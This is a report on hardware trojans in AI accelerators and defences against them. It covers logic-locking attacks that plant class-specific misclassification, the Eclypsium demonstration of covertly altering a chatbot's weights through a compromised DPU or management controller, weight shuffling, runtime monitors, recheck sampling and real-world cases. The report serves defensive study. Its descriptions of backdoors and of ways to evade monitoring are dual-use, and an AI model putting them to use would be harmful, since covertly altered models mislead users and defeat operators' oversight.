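The contest that Knechtel, Eslami and Pagliarini describe is the most thorough test so far. Four blue teams, with 23 designers in total, protected layouts of six encryption circuits against a red team of three specialists. The layouts used an academic version of a 7-nanometre process. The blue teams spent an estimated 3,240 hours and the red team 1,080, or about 141 hours per defender and 360 per attacker.

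The organisers banned filler cells and spare gates on both sides, because an attacker can delete them without disturbing the rest of the chip. The protected layouts also had to do the same job as the originals, meet their timing limits and follow all manufacturing rules. The organisers counted any 20 or more adjacent free sites as a region an attacker could exploit. The AES circuit was the largest of the six, with 263,618 cells. Before protection, its exploitable regions contained 662,065 sites, and about 64% of its wiring tracks were free.

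All four blue teams made the circuits smaller and shifted cells to break up the remaining gaps. Three added buffers, which are gates that strengthen a signal without changing it. One team also added logic-locking gates and rerouted some wires through the upper layers, where there is usually more room.

The red team wrote software that tried to insert each trojan at three levels of effort. At the higher levels, it first removed unnecessary buffers and shrank oversized gates to free up space. The trojans leaked data, caused errors or wasted power. Knechtel and colleagues concluded that even highly optimised layouts kept some weaknesses the red team could exploit.

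Knechtel and colleagues made the red team's job easier by giving both sides the timing limits and a list of the registers that held sensitive data. A foundry employee might have to work these out from the layout. The trojans also did not have to be stealthy, and factory tests might have exposed some of them. But an attacker may need only one suitable gap, and AI accelerators can have thousands of times as many cells as the contest circuits. Commercial design software also has no built-in function for this kind of protection, so most current chips probably have more free space than the contest layouts.

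A dense layout still helps, because an attacker who has to rearrange legitimate cells to make room leaves more differences visible under an electron microscope. It does not stop an attacker who changes dopants or swaps look-alike cells, since neither change needs extra space.

### Logic locking

Logic locking hides part of a circuit's function from the foundry. The designer adds gates that depend on a secret key and loads the key only after the chips come back. In a simple version, one bit of the key feeds an XOR gate on a wire, and a wrong bit inverts the signal. The foundry can see the gate but doesn't know whether the correct bit is 0 or 1.

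Logic locking hides what a circuit does, which makes it harder for an attacker to place a precise trojan in it. *TroLLoc* (2024) combines locking with a hardened layout, so that the locking gates also fill free space a trojan could use. Unlike filler, these gates can't be deleted without breaking the circuit. But an attacker doesn't need the key to build a kill switch on the clock signal. Locking also doesn't protect against anyone who knows the key, which may include the designer's own staff.

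The foundry may be able to work out the key too. In a SAT attack, it buys a working chip and uses a logic solver to find inputs for which different keys would give different outputs. Each answer from the working chip rules out some wrong keys. Designers responded with locks whose wrong keys cause very few errors, so that each answer rules out very little. For two well-known schemes with a key of *k* bits:

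share of inputs that a wrong key corrupts = 1 ÷ 2ᵏ

With a 32-bit key, a wrong key spoils only one input in about 4.3 billion.

A circuit that is almost always right but occasionally wrong behaves much like one with a backdoor. *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* describes an attack that uses this similarity, in which a foundry makes more locked accelerators than the customer ordered, gives them a carefully chosen wrong key and sells them on the grey market. The key makes the chips misclassify one category of picture and has little effect on the others.

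Hongye Xu and colleagues simulated the attack in PyTorch on three networks, each with a lock on a single neuron. They froze the networks' weights and searched for a key with the method normally used to train weights. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Network | Pictures | Class attacked | Change in that class | Average change in the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | MNIST | 1 | −37.4 | −3.1 |
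| MLP | MNIST | 6 | −41.9 | +0.1 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 1 | −50.6 | −2.4 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 6 | −65.0 | −1.5 |
| ResNeXt29 | CIFAR-10 | 1 | −69.5 | −1.7 |
| ResNeXt29 | CIFAR-10 | 6 | −78.6 | −1.7 |

The averages do not show some side effects. In the first row, the key also cut accuracy on class 9 by 22 points. In ResNeXt29, the largest network, the attack did not get weaker when the locked circuit computed several neurons, as circuits in real accelerators do.

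Locking is still useful despite this attack. A chip that the designer unlocked with the right key works as intended, so the danger is to people who buy from unofficial sellers. These buyers could also detect the backdoor quite easily by testing each class separately. With 100 test pictures per class, chance shifts a class's measured accuracy by around five points, far less than the smallest drop in the table. In the last row, even accuracy over all ten classes falls by about nine points. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their trigger is not very stealthy and suggest that later attacks could target rarer features.

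Choosing the lock is harder. If wrong keys caused errors everywhere, nobody could use a wrong key as a hidden backdoor, but a SAT attack would find the right key more easily. Locking the control logic, so that the chip doesn't run at all with a wrong key, might work better, though Xu and colleagues did not test that.

### Bitstreams and memory

An FPGA owner who enforces both signatures and encryption makes it much harder for anyone else to load new circuitry, despite the flaws in some chips. Neither measure protects against a trojan added before the design is signed and encrypted. If a doctored compiler inserts one, as in the FINN experiment, the owner will sign and encrypt it along with the rest of the design.

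Some methods of encrypting external memory protect against interposers. The technology site ServeTheHome reported from the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that memory encryption in AMD's Versal Premium Gen 2 uses rolling counters to block replay attacks. In a replay attack, an interposer records an encrypted block and later sends it back in place of newer data. The counter changes with each write, so the old block fails the check. A counter can also make the same data look different each time it is encrypted, which would defeat TEE.fail's dictionary of repeated values.

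### Tamper-resistant packaging

Someone with physical access to the finished chip can try to read or edit it through the back of the silicon. AMD has usually left it to owners to prevent that access, and its *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026) takes the same position on another optical attack on encrypted 7-series bitstreams. For higher-risk systems, AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* suggests embedding the chip in resin or putting it in an enclosure that reacts to being opened, typically by erasing the keys.

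In November 2026 AMD announced Versal TR (for "tamper-resistant"), a line of chips with built-in protection from physical attacks. The company's press release, reprinted as TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, describes a die full of sensors that AMD bonds to the main one. This second die covers the entire back of the chip and is supposed to detect physical attacks. If someone tampers with it or removes it, the chip won't start. The chips also have a detector for voltage glitches, including glitches on two supply lines at once.

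These chips are AI accelerators as well as FPGAs, and can perform up to 369 trillion 8-bit operations a second. They also support signature methods designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. AMD expects to ship the first samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028. The release includes no test results, so it is unknown how well the shield resists attacks by a skilled laboratory.

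If it works, the shield should stop lasers, optical probes and ion beams that come through the back of the chip. It does not address trojans added during design or at the foundry. The protective die is also a chip, so its design and manufacture add another supply chain to check.

Protection that depends on a closed package can fail once someone opens it. AMD's *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices* concerns FPGAs made of several dies in one package. These FPGAs treat the links between dies as internal, so an attacker who takes the package apart and reaches the links can read the unencrypted configuration. AMD has published a mitigation.

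### Custody records and attestation

A custody record lists everyone who held a chip between the factory and the server, with dates, serial numbers and seal numbers. It makes swapping a chip in a warehouse riskier and gives investigators a starting point. But the people who fill it in can falsify it, and an intelligence agency may be able to open a box and replace the seals. Buyers can make targeting harder by taking chips at random from a distributor's general stock, so that nobody knows in advance which ones they will get. They can also take apart and photograph a few of the chips they receive.

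Some chips help with this check. *JTAG Monitor*, a product page from the FPGA maker Microchip, lists a way to verify that nobody altered a device on its way to the customer. The owner can also have the chip compute a hash of its configuration at any time, which would reveal a later change to the loaded circuit.

An attestation report lets a remote customer check a chip's firmware, the basic software that runs it. When the machine starts, the chip computes a hash of its firmware. The customer sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs the number and the hash with a secret key from the manufacturer. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The customer then checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved firmware.

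A valid attestation report is good evidence that a chip came from the official factory and is running approved firmware, provided nobody has stolen the key, as TEE.fail did with an interposer. It is not evidence that the chip's circuits are unaltered. If a foundry put a trojan in the multipliers, the firmware would still have the right hash and the key would still produce a valid signature.

Attestation can cover a little more on an FPGA, where the hash may include the bitstream. It would then detect a bitstream swapped after approval, but not a trojan in the approved version or in the fixed silicon. On any chip, a trojan near the signing circuit might copy the key or change the hash before the chip signs it.

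### Shuffling the weights

The weight-swapping trojan in the Xilinx accelerator finds its targets by their addresses in memory. An owner can move the weights around without changing what the network computes. Suppose two neurons produce 5 and 2, and the next layer multiplies them by 3 and 4:

3 × 5 + 4 × 2 = 23

If the owner swaps the two neurons and their weights, the sum becomes 4 × 2 + 3 × 5, which is still 23. A trojan that replaces whichever weight comes first with −3 would change the result in the original order to −3 × 5 + 4 × 2 = −7, as the attacker planned. After the swap, the result would be −3 × 2 + 3 × 5 = 9, which may be harmless.

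The same works for a whole layer. Let *W*₁ and *W*₂ be the weights of two successive layers and *P* a reordering of the neurons between them:

*W*₂ *f*(*W*₁*x*) = (*W*₂*P*ᵀ) *f*(*PW*₁*x*)

The two sides are equal because *f* acts on each neuron separately. Even ten neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders. The owner can also shuffle the final outputs and have the host computer restore their order.

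Shuffling adds almost no computation while the chip is running, since a trusted computer reorders the weights before loading them. The owner should repeat it regularly, because an attacker who extracts the shuffled model could program the trojan with the new addresses. The case for this defence rests on calculation rather than an experiment on a tampered chip. A trojan that recognises weights by their values, as Warnecke and colleagues proposed, could find them wherever they are stored. Shuffling is also of little use for a chip with the network built into its circuits. The order of the weights makes no difference to a trojan that forces random errors, and a thief who steals shuffled weights gets a model that works just as well.

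### Monitoring the chip at work

An operator can also monitor a running accelerator for unusual activity. *Runtime Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI Accelerators Using Performance Counters* (Rahaman, Chatterjee and Bhunia, 2025) proposes counters inside the accelerator that record, for each layer, how many outputs are zero, the average, largest and smallest values, and the amount of computation. A small model on the same chip learns to tell normal patterns from suspicious ones and can raise an alarm or stop the computation.

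The detector was up to 97% accurate at recognising pictures altered with DeepFool, a method that changes a picture as little as possible to make a network misclassify it. The detector had been trained on DeepFool pictures, and the researchers did not test it on hardware trojans. In *Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses*, Rahaman, Paria and colleagues recommend such counters for small devices because the counters need few resources.

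The counters might detect HAMLOCK, which depends on a few neurons producing unusually high values. They would probably be worse at detecting the FINN-Tro trojan, which changes only the final logits, so every earlier layer looks normal. A foundry that can add a trojan can also tamper with the counters. Measurements from outside the chip, such as its response time or power draw, are harder for the trojan to falsify but less detailed.

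False alarms are another problem. If the detector wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary inputs, a service with a million requests a day would have 30,000 false alarms a day.

The operator can guard against theft by limiting how much data leaves the server. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, sending out a 70-gigabyte model over the network would take at least 70 days, though a key is small enough to get out at once.

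### Rechecking answers on different hardware

Running the same input on another kind of chip can expose a wrong answer even if nobody knows how the trojan works. Rechecking everything doubles the work or worse, so an operator may choose a random sample. If the operator rechecks a share *r* of the answers and the trojan alters a share *q*, the chance of catching it within *N* answers follows the same formula as the sampling of chips:

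chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *rq*)ᴺ

Suppose the operator rechecks 1% of answers and the trojan alters one in 1,000. Then *rq* is 0.00001, and the number of answers needed for a 95% chance of detection is:

*N* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 300,000

A service that gives 100 answers a second would reach 300,000 answers in 50 minutes, while a hospital that analyses 1,000 scans a day would take 300 days. By then, either would have given out about 300 altered answers.

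Sampling is much weaker against an attacker who needs only one wrong answer. If the operator rechecks 1% of answers, it has a 1% chance of catching the wrong one, however many answers the service gives. The table shows how this changes with the sample size.

| Share rechecked | Chance of catching a single altered answer | Altered answers before a 50% chance of detection | Altered answers before a 95% chance |
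|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 1% | 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 10% | 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 5 |

Operators can improve on a purely random sample by always rechecking the answers that could do the most harm. They should choose the sample after the accelerator has answered, so that a trojan can't stay inactive only for the answers that will be checked. The second chip should come from a different designer and foundry, and share no IP cores with the first, or it might contain the same trojan.

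Rechecking a result on a second chip won't reveal a backdoor that is entirely in the model, because both chips will usually give the same wrong answer. HAMLOCK needs its altered chip, so a clean chip would return the right answer and the two results would differ. The comparison could also catch the backdoors of Möller and colleagues, which depend on rounding, even though neither chip had been tampered with. Rechecking can't detect a trojan that only leaks data.

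### Rounding differences and costs

If the network uses 8-bit integers, any mismatch deserves attention. With floating-point numbers, requiring an exact match would cause constant false alarms from rounding. For a classifier, the operator can instead allow a small difference in the logits. The HAMLOCK example raised one logit from 2 to 12, far more than rounding would. But if two logits are nearly equal, rounding alone can change the answer, and the operator can't easily tell whether an attack caused the change.

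Language models make this harder because each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose rounding changes one token in 1,000. The chance that two chips write different versions of a 500-token answer is then:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

If the operator rechecked 10,000 answers and the trojan had altered one in 1,000, about ten real cases would be hidden among some 3,900 harmless differences. A better check is to give the second chip the first chip's text and have it calculate the logits for every position. A token that the second chip also ranks at or near the top is probably fine, while one to which it gives a very low probability is suspicious. The second chip can process all the positions together, which is usually much faster than generating the answer again. The comparison still works if the service picks its tokens partly at random, but the operator has to allow for legitimate unlikely choices.

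A real mismatch can also come from a faulty chip. Repeating the input on the suspect chip helps narrow down the cause, since a trojan triggered by that input should act again, while a transient fault probably won't recur. A trojan triggered by a counter might not act again on the repeat, so one correct result doesn't rule out a trojan.

Rechecking a 1% sample of answers on a second chip adds 1% to the computing bill if each answer costs the same on both chips. If the second chip is an ordinary processor and each answer costs ten times as much there, it adds 10%. The operator also has to maintain the model on two systems, keep users' inputs long enough to recheck them and pay someone to investigate the alarms. A car can't wait for a later check, so it would need two different accelerators processing every camera image and a safe way to respond when their results differ.

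## What has happened outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported finding malicious logic in a deployed AI accelerator, whether a TPU, a GPU or an FPGA. Researchers built every publicly described trojan for these chips to find out what was possible. The closest real-world cases involve other kinds of chips, circuit boards or firmware, or are accusations made without evidence.

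### The hidden function in the ProASIC3

The best-documented case involves the ProASIC3, an FPGA used in military and industrial equipment. Actel designed the chip in 2002 and launched it in 2005, and Microsemi later bought the company. Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*, reported that the chip had an undocumented way to access it.

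Skorobogatov and Woods found the chip's hidden functions through its JTAG port, a standard connection for testing and programming chips. They scanned the port for commands and checked which of the chip's registers each one could change. They also found hints about unused spaces in the files that Actel's design software produces for programming the chip. Some of the hidden functions needed a secret key. The researchers estimated that ordinary power-analysis equipment would take hundreds of years to extract a key with this level of protection, but their own more sensitive technique took about a day.

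According to the researchers' announcement, reproduced in Schneier (2012), *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, an attacker with the key could disable or reprogram the chip even if the owner had locked it. The function was in the silicon, so an owner could not remove it by loading new firmware.

Microsemi replied that this was an internal facility for factory tests and failure analysis. eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries* quotes the company as saying that it disables the facility in every chip it ships, and that only someone with the customer's own passcode can access it afterwards. Customers could also choose a security setting that blocked all passcodes, including those for the test facility.

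The researchers disputed how well this worked. They said that customers had to program a special fuse before their passcode protected the hidden function, and that Actel did not tell them this. Computerwoche's *Microsemi denies existence of backdoor in its chips researchers disagree* reports that even then, the researchers' technique could recover the passcode in hours. Microsemi said it could not confirm the attack without the researchers' equipment. The researchers answered that a published patent described the method.

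The researchers found that the key was the same in all ProASIC3, Igloo, Fusion and SmartFusion chips, so it almost certainly came from the manufacturer. This makes it unlikely that they tested a used chip in which a previous owner had left the key, a possibility SecurityWeek raised.

The function was probably not a hardware trojan inserted at a foundry, because the shared key and the hints in Actel's own files both point to the designer. Rumours about Chinese manufacturers planting backdoors spread after an early draft of the paper became public by accident in May 2012, as Skorobogatov recalls in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*.

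Nobody seems to have settled whether Actel meant the function as a backdoor. The simpler explanation is that it was a test facility, since chip makers need some way to examine faulty parts. The difference matters little to the chip's owner, because anyone who extracts the shared key can use the function either way.

### Implants on Supermicro boards

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had put tiny chips on server circuit boards made for Supermicro, a US company. According to the story, subcontractors in China added the chips during manufacture, and the boards reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg relied on 17 unnamed sources.

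In 2018 Bloomberg reported that malicious chips had been planted on Supermicro's server boards. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in unusual detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro then hired an outside firm to test samples of its boards, and the firm found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a second article in 2021. Eight years after the first story, nobody has produced an altered board for others to examine.

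The attack Bloomberg described was technically possible. At a Chaos Computer Club congress in December 2018, the security researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated that a very small part on a Supermicro board could change data on its way to the management controller, a separate small computer that lets technicians control a server remotely. His demonstration is not evidence that anyone used the method, and the allegation remains unsubstantiated. Even in Bloomberg's account, the attackers added a part to a board and did not alter the processor's own circuits.

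An attacker can now get much the same control without an implant. *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* describes two flaws from 2025 that let someone who can already update the controller install persistent malicious firmware. One existed because Supermicro had not fully fixed an earlier flaw that Nvidia had discovered. If intruders broke into the servers that distribute updates, customers could unknowingly install the malicious firmware themselves.

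### Equipment opened on its way to the customer

Interception in transit is the only practice in this record that is described in an attacker's own documents. An internal NSA document from 2010, published by the journalist Glenn Greenwald in 2014, describes how staff diverted shipments of network equipment to a secret location. There they installed beacons, implants that connect back to the agency, then repacked the devices and sent them on. One beacon made contact several months later and gave the agency access to the network. One of the published photographs shows staff opening a Cisco box.

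Cisco's chief executive complained in a letter to President Obama, and the company later offered to ship sensitive customers' equipment to addresses unconnected to them, so that the label would not identify the buyer.

The leaked documents describe firmware and added components. They do not mention AI accelerators. They also do not mention rewired chips, which is consistent with the limits on altering a chip in transit.

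### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a weaker AI chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips was mature.

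Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would allow remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips also had no kill switches or spyware, and argued against ever adding them because hackers would find them too.

The regulator seems never to have published technical evidence, and Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying the H20. The dispute also had commercial and political causes, since Washington had just let Nvidia resume sales after a ban of about three months and Beijing wanted its companies to use Chinese chips. The accusation is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor.

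Nvidia's denial is also hard to check. The accusation was against Nvidia as the chip's designer, so its own layout could not serve as a trusted reference. Inspectors would have to work out what the circuits do on a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

### A chatbot altered through its server

The most recent case is a demonstration rather than an attack. On 29 October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published research on changing a language model's answers by compromising the server it runs on. Eclypsium's announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), names Nvidia as a partner in the work. CNN reported the story first, under the headline *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026). The researchers changed the model's weights in memory, but altered no circuitry in the GPU or any other chip.

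They reached the server's memory through one of its smaller computers. *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of CNN's story, names two ways in. One is the management controller, the same kind of component as in the Supermicro case. The other is the data processing unit (DPU), which handles network traffic, encryption and some security tasks for the main processor. An attacker who controls the DPU can read and change code and data in the machine's memory, but only if the security settings that would prevent this are off.

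In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, a 2026 conference talk, Eclypsium researchers Lyakhov and Michael describe a way to take over Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU. They bypass the check meant to stop it from starting with unapproved firmware, install malware that loads before the operating system, and use the DPU's direct access to memory to attack the host.

In one test, the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of getting immediate help. The attack takes less than a minute and users notice nothing, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026).

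A check of the model file would not have caught Eclypsium's change to the weights, because it comes after the server has verified and loaded the file. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure and turn chatbots* (2026) quotes Eclypsium calling this an "integrity gap" between the model that was loaded and the one producing the answers. The weight-swapping trojan in the Xilinx accelerator exploited the same gap from inside the chip. Reloading the weights would repair a model altered by Eclypsium's method, at least until the attacker changed them again.

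Nvidia responded that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protection blocks this route. Both companies had a commercial interest, since Eclypsium sells firmware monitoring and Nvidia was announcing a security platform at the time. But CNN consulted two independent hardware experts, who found the results credible. The demonstration is good evidence that someone who controls a badly configured server can secretly change a model's answers to users. It provides no evidence about trojans in silicon, though attackers who can use this route have less reason to build them.

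### Counterfeit accelerators

Counterfeits show that altered hardware reaches buyers. Repairers have opened graphics cards sold as Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that many people also use for AI, and found an older chip relabelled as the newer one, or no chip at all. Workshops in China also move genuine RTX 4090 chips to new circuit boards with twice the memory and sell them for AI work. The modified cards are useful to their buyers, but people whom Nvidia has not approved have handled them, and some are sold far from where they were modified.

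The trade in older chips gives an idea of the scale of counterfeiting. A US Senate inquiry that reported in 2012 found about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeits in the defence supply chain over two years, involving more than a million parts. In the same year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that none of the 16 military-grade parts it had bought online was genuine. Sellers had supplied some of them under part numbers that the auditors had invented.

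Osborne warned in TechTarget in November 2026 that counterfeit chips were still entering global distribution channels. Export controls probably make the problem worse for AI accelerators, because a buyer of smuggled chips can't easily ask the manufacturer to check them. Large cloud companies buy directly from the manufacturer, so they are less exposed. Counterfeit TPUs are unlikely to be a problem, since Google mostly rents TPUs out from its own data centres.

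None of these fakes is known to have contained a trojan. Counterfeiters want to sell a cheap part at the price of an expensive one, and designing malicious logic would add to their costs. Buyers also tend to discover fakes because they work badly, whereas a spy would supply a chip that worked perfectly. These cases therefore show that a chip with a trojan could reach buyers the same way, but they provide little evidence about whether any has.

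### Rare, or just unseen?

Some of this record suggests that attackers don't bother with trojans because they have easier options, such as exploiting flaws in management controllers. NVIDIA's own security team found 18 flaws in the firmware of one widely used type of controller. In August 2026 the company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new ones in controllers from makers including Dell, HPE and Supermicro, and counted 86,000 controllers that anyone could reach over the internet (TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*). Criminals or spies have used at least one such flaw, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in June 2025, according to Cybersecurity News.

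A trojan is also a poor choice for an attacker, who has to plan it long before the chip goes into service, can't correct a mistake in it, and may not know which model the chip will run. If someone finds it, every chip made from the same masks is evidence, and suspicion falls on a few companies. A foundry caught altering its customers' designs could lose most of its business. Malicious firmware can do much of the same damage, and the attacker can delete it afterwards.

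This argument is strongest for criminals, who only need an attack that works today. It is weaker for an intelligence agency that wants access for a decade, including to machines with well-protected firmware. It also depends on easier attacks continuing to work. Eclypsium's method fails when the right protections are enabled, so altered silicon would become relatively more attractive if servers were better configured.

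Trojans may be going unseen because few people look for them, since a thorough inspection is slow and destroys the chip. Even flaws in publicly readable code can last a long time. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source code behind most server firmware, that went unnoticed for 18 years until the company's researchers found it with an AI model. The ProASIC3 had been on sale for about seven years before Skorobogatov and Woods published its hidden function.

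The same discovery also supports the other argument, because an attacker who knew of the EDK II flaw had less need for a trojan. The fix could take months to reach machines in use.

Secrecy is another reason for the lack of public reports. An agency that found a foreign trojan might prefer to study it or feed it false data rather than disclose it. In September 2013 the New York Times reported, from leaked budget documents, that the NSA had found ways into some encryption chips used by businesses and governments, either by working with chip makers to insert backdoors or by exploiting existing flaws. The documents did not show which method was used on any given chip. If any chip makers did insert backdoors, at least one real case is missing from the public record.

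How much the lack of discoveries should reassure anyone depends on how hard people have looked. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a probability *p* that a particular accelerator model has a trojan. Let *s* be the chance that someone has inspected that model properly and would have reported the result, and *d* the chance that such an inspection finds the trojan. If nobody has reported one, the probability becomes:

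*p*(1 − *sd*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *sd*) + 1 − *p*]

With *p* = 10%, *s* = 1% and *d* = 90%, the probability is 9.9%, so the absence of reports has barely changed the analyst's estimate. If *s* were 50%, the probability would fall to 5.8%. These numbers are invented, but the true value of *s* for AI accelerators is probably much closer to 1% than to 50%.

The argument that attackers have easier options therefore has to rest on their costs and motives. These support it fairly well, and trojans in AI accelerators are probably rare, though nobody has measured how rare.

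Systematic inspection could show how common altered chips are. A laboratory would buy accelerators from many sources, compare them under a microscope with layouts obtained from their designers, and publish the result for every chip, including the clean ones. If 300 chips chosen at random all proved clean, the share of altered chips would very likely be below 1%, at least for changes the microscope can detect. The sample should cover many models and include chips from sensitive places such as government data centres, which a targeted attack would single out. Finding several trojans would refute the idea that attackers don't bother to alter chips. Later leaks or declassified files could also refute it by showing that an agency had planted trojans.

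### What governments require

The US government has worried about chip tampering for more than twenty years. In February 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that chip production was moving abroad and that an adversary could alter military chips during manufacture. It concluded that neither electrical testing nor taking chips apart could reliably reveal such changes. In 2007 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme to detect them, and much of the academic work on hardware trojans followed.

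A 2012 Pentagon instruction required chips made specially for its critical systems to come from accredited suppliers. The rule does not cover GPUs or other AI accelerators bought on the open market. Accredited suppliers also can't make the most advanced chips, and the Pentagon has been moving towards judging chips on evidence about how companies designed, made and tested them. The NSA's guidance on FPGAs and ASICs is part of that effort.

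Other rules deal with where a chip comes from. From December 2027, a law that Congress passed in 2022 will bar US agencies from buying electronics that contain chips made by three Chinese manufacturers, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. China has gone further for AI. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones. Both policies reduce the risk of tampering by a rival state, but domestic chips can also contain trojans.

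The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, due to apply in full from December 2027, sets general security duties for products with digital parts. Manufacturers must check the components they buy and fix vulnerabilities, and ASICs and FPGAs with security functions face stricter assessment. The Act does not require manufacturers to search the silicon for added gates. No US rule appears to require a private company to check its AI accelerators for trojans.

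US export controls govern who may receive advanced AI chips, which is a different question from whether anyone has altered them. The two meet in the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 that would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. One proposed method needs little or no new circuitry. As in attestation, a trusted server sends the chip a random number to sign, but it also times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond:

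greatest possible distance = 300 km per millisecond × reply time ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip, or at least its key, is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The check reveals only a rough location and can't switch anything off. A foreign buyer would still have to trust the manufacturer that the chip contains nothing more. The Chinese regulator said it doubted this about the H20.
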